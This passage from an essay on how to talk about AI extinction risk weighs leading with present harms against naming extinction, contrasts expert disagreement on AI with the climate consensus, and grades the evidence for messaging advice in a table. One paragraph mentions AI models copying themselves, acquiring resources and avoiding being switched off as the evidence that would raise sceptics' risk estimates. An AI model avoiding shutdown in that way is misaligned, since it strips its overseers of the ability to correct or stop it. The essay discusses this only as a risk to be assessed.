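People who lead with present harms reply that choosing an emphasis is not concealment. A doctor who talks to a smoker about breathlessness before cancer hides nothing if she answers truthfully when he asks about cancer. The founder who argued against opening with extinction accepts that the risk is real and thinks work on it should continue.

The reply holds only if the reasons a speaker gives are enough to justify what he asks for. Concern about children is enough to justify testing chatbots before release, so a campaigner can honestly ask for tests on that ground, whatever else he fears. But it is not enough to justify a worldwide ban on superintelligence, so someone who wants the ban has to mention extinction, or his listeners will wonder what he is leaving out. This settles part of the disagreement, because Trippenbach and colleagues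 mostly want tests and audits, while MIRI and ControlAI want a ban.

### How AI differs from climate change

Much of the advice above comes from experiments on climate messages, and climate change and AI extinction differ most in how far experts agree. Climate scientists overwhelmingly agree that people are warming the planet. On extinction by AI, the positions are nearly balanced. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analyses public arguments about AI, in which 106 conclusions about existential risk were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher and sceptic, and Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do today, but they disagree about what it will do next and why.

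Discussion doesn't easily resolve such disagreements. Karger's institute brought together 22 people, half concerned about AI and half sceptical, who spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. The concerned group put the risk by 2100 at about 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. The organisers looked for questions that would be answered by 2030, and the best one they found was expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

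A speaker on AI therefore can't appeal to a scientific consensus the way a climate scientist can. The 2023 statement is the nearest equivalent, but its signatories agreed that the risk deserves priority, not that extinction is likely. A speaker who presents it as a settled scientific finding overstates it, and listeners can easily find that out.

People who warn of AI extinction have one advantage, because they can point to the attack on Hugging Face, which listeners can check for themselves. Karger's sceptics said they would raise their estimate of the risk tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, if an independent body concluded that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The break-in is the kind of evidence they had in mind, but it does not meet that condition. Even after such a finding, their estimate would be far below the concerned group's, so presenting an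 incident as proof that AI will cause extinction would be a mistake.

The table sets out how directly the evidence supports each piece of advice.

| Advice | Where the evidence comes from | Kind of support |
|---|---|---|
| Lead with jobs or children to get people to act | Rankings of AI messages | Experiment on AI, with no measure of trust |
| Cite an incident that people can check | Engagious's focus groups | Small test on AI, with no control group |
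| Name extinction to lawmakers | ControlAI's own count of supporters | Record of a campaign, with no comparison |
| Give a range, not a single figure | Predictions of sea level rise | Experiment on another subject |
| Avoid bullying language | Vaccine messages | Experiment on another subject |
| Explain why the remedy would work | Health messages, mostly | Experiments on personal remedies |
| Grade one's own forecasts in public | Weather forecasts and the advice of Rode and Fischbeck | Analogy |
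| Never hide the real view | Scientists' carbon footprints, L'Aquila | Analogy |

The time scale differs too. Many climate projections run to 2100, and most of the people who made them will have died by then. Hubinger's decade ends in 2036 and the year in Kokotajlo's title ends in fifteen months, so both men can expect to be alive to answer for their forecasts.
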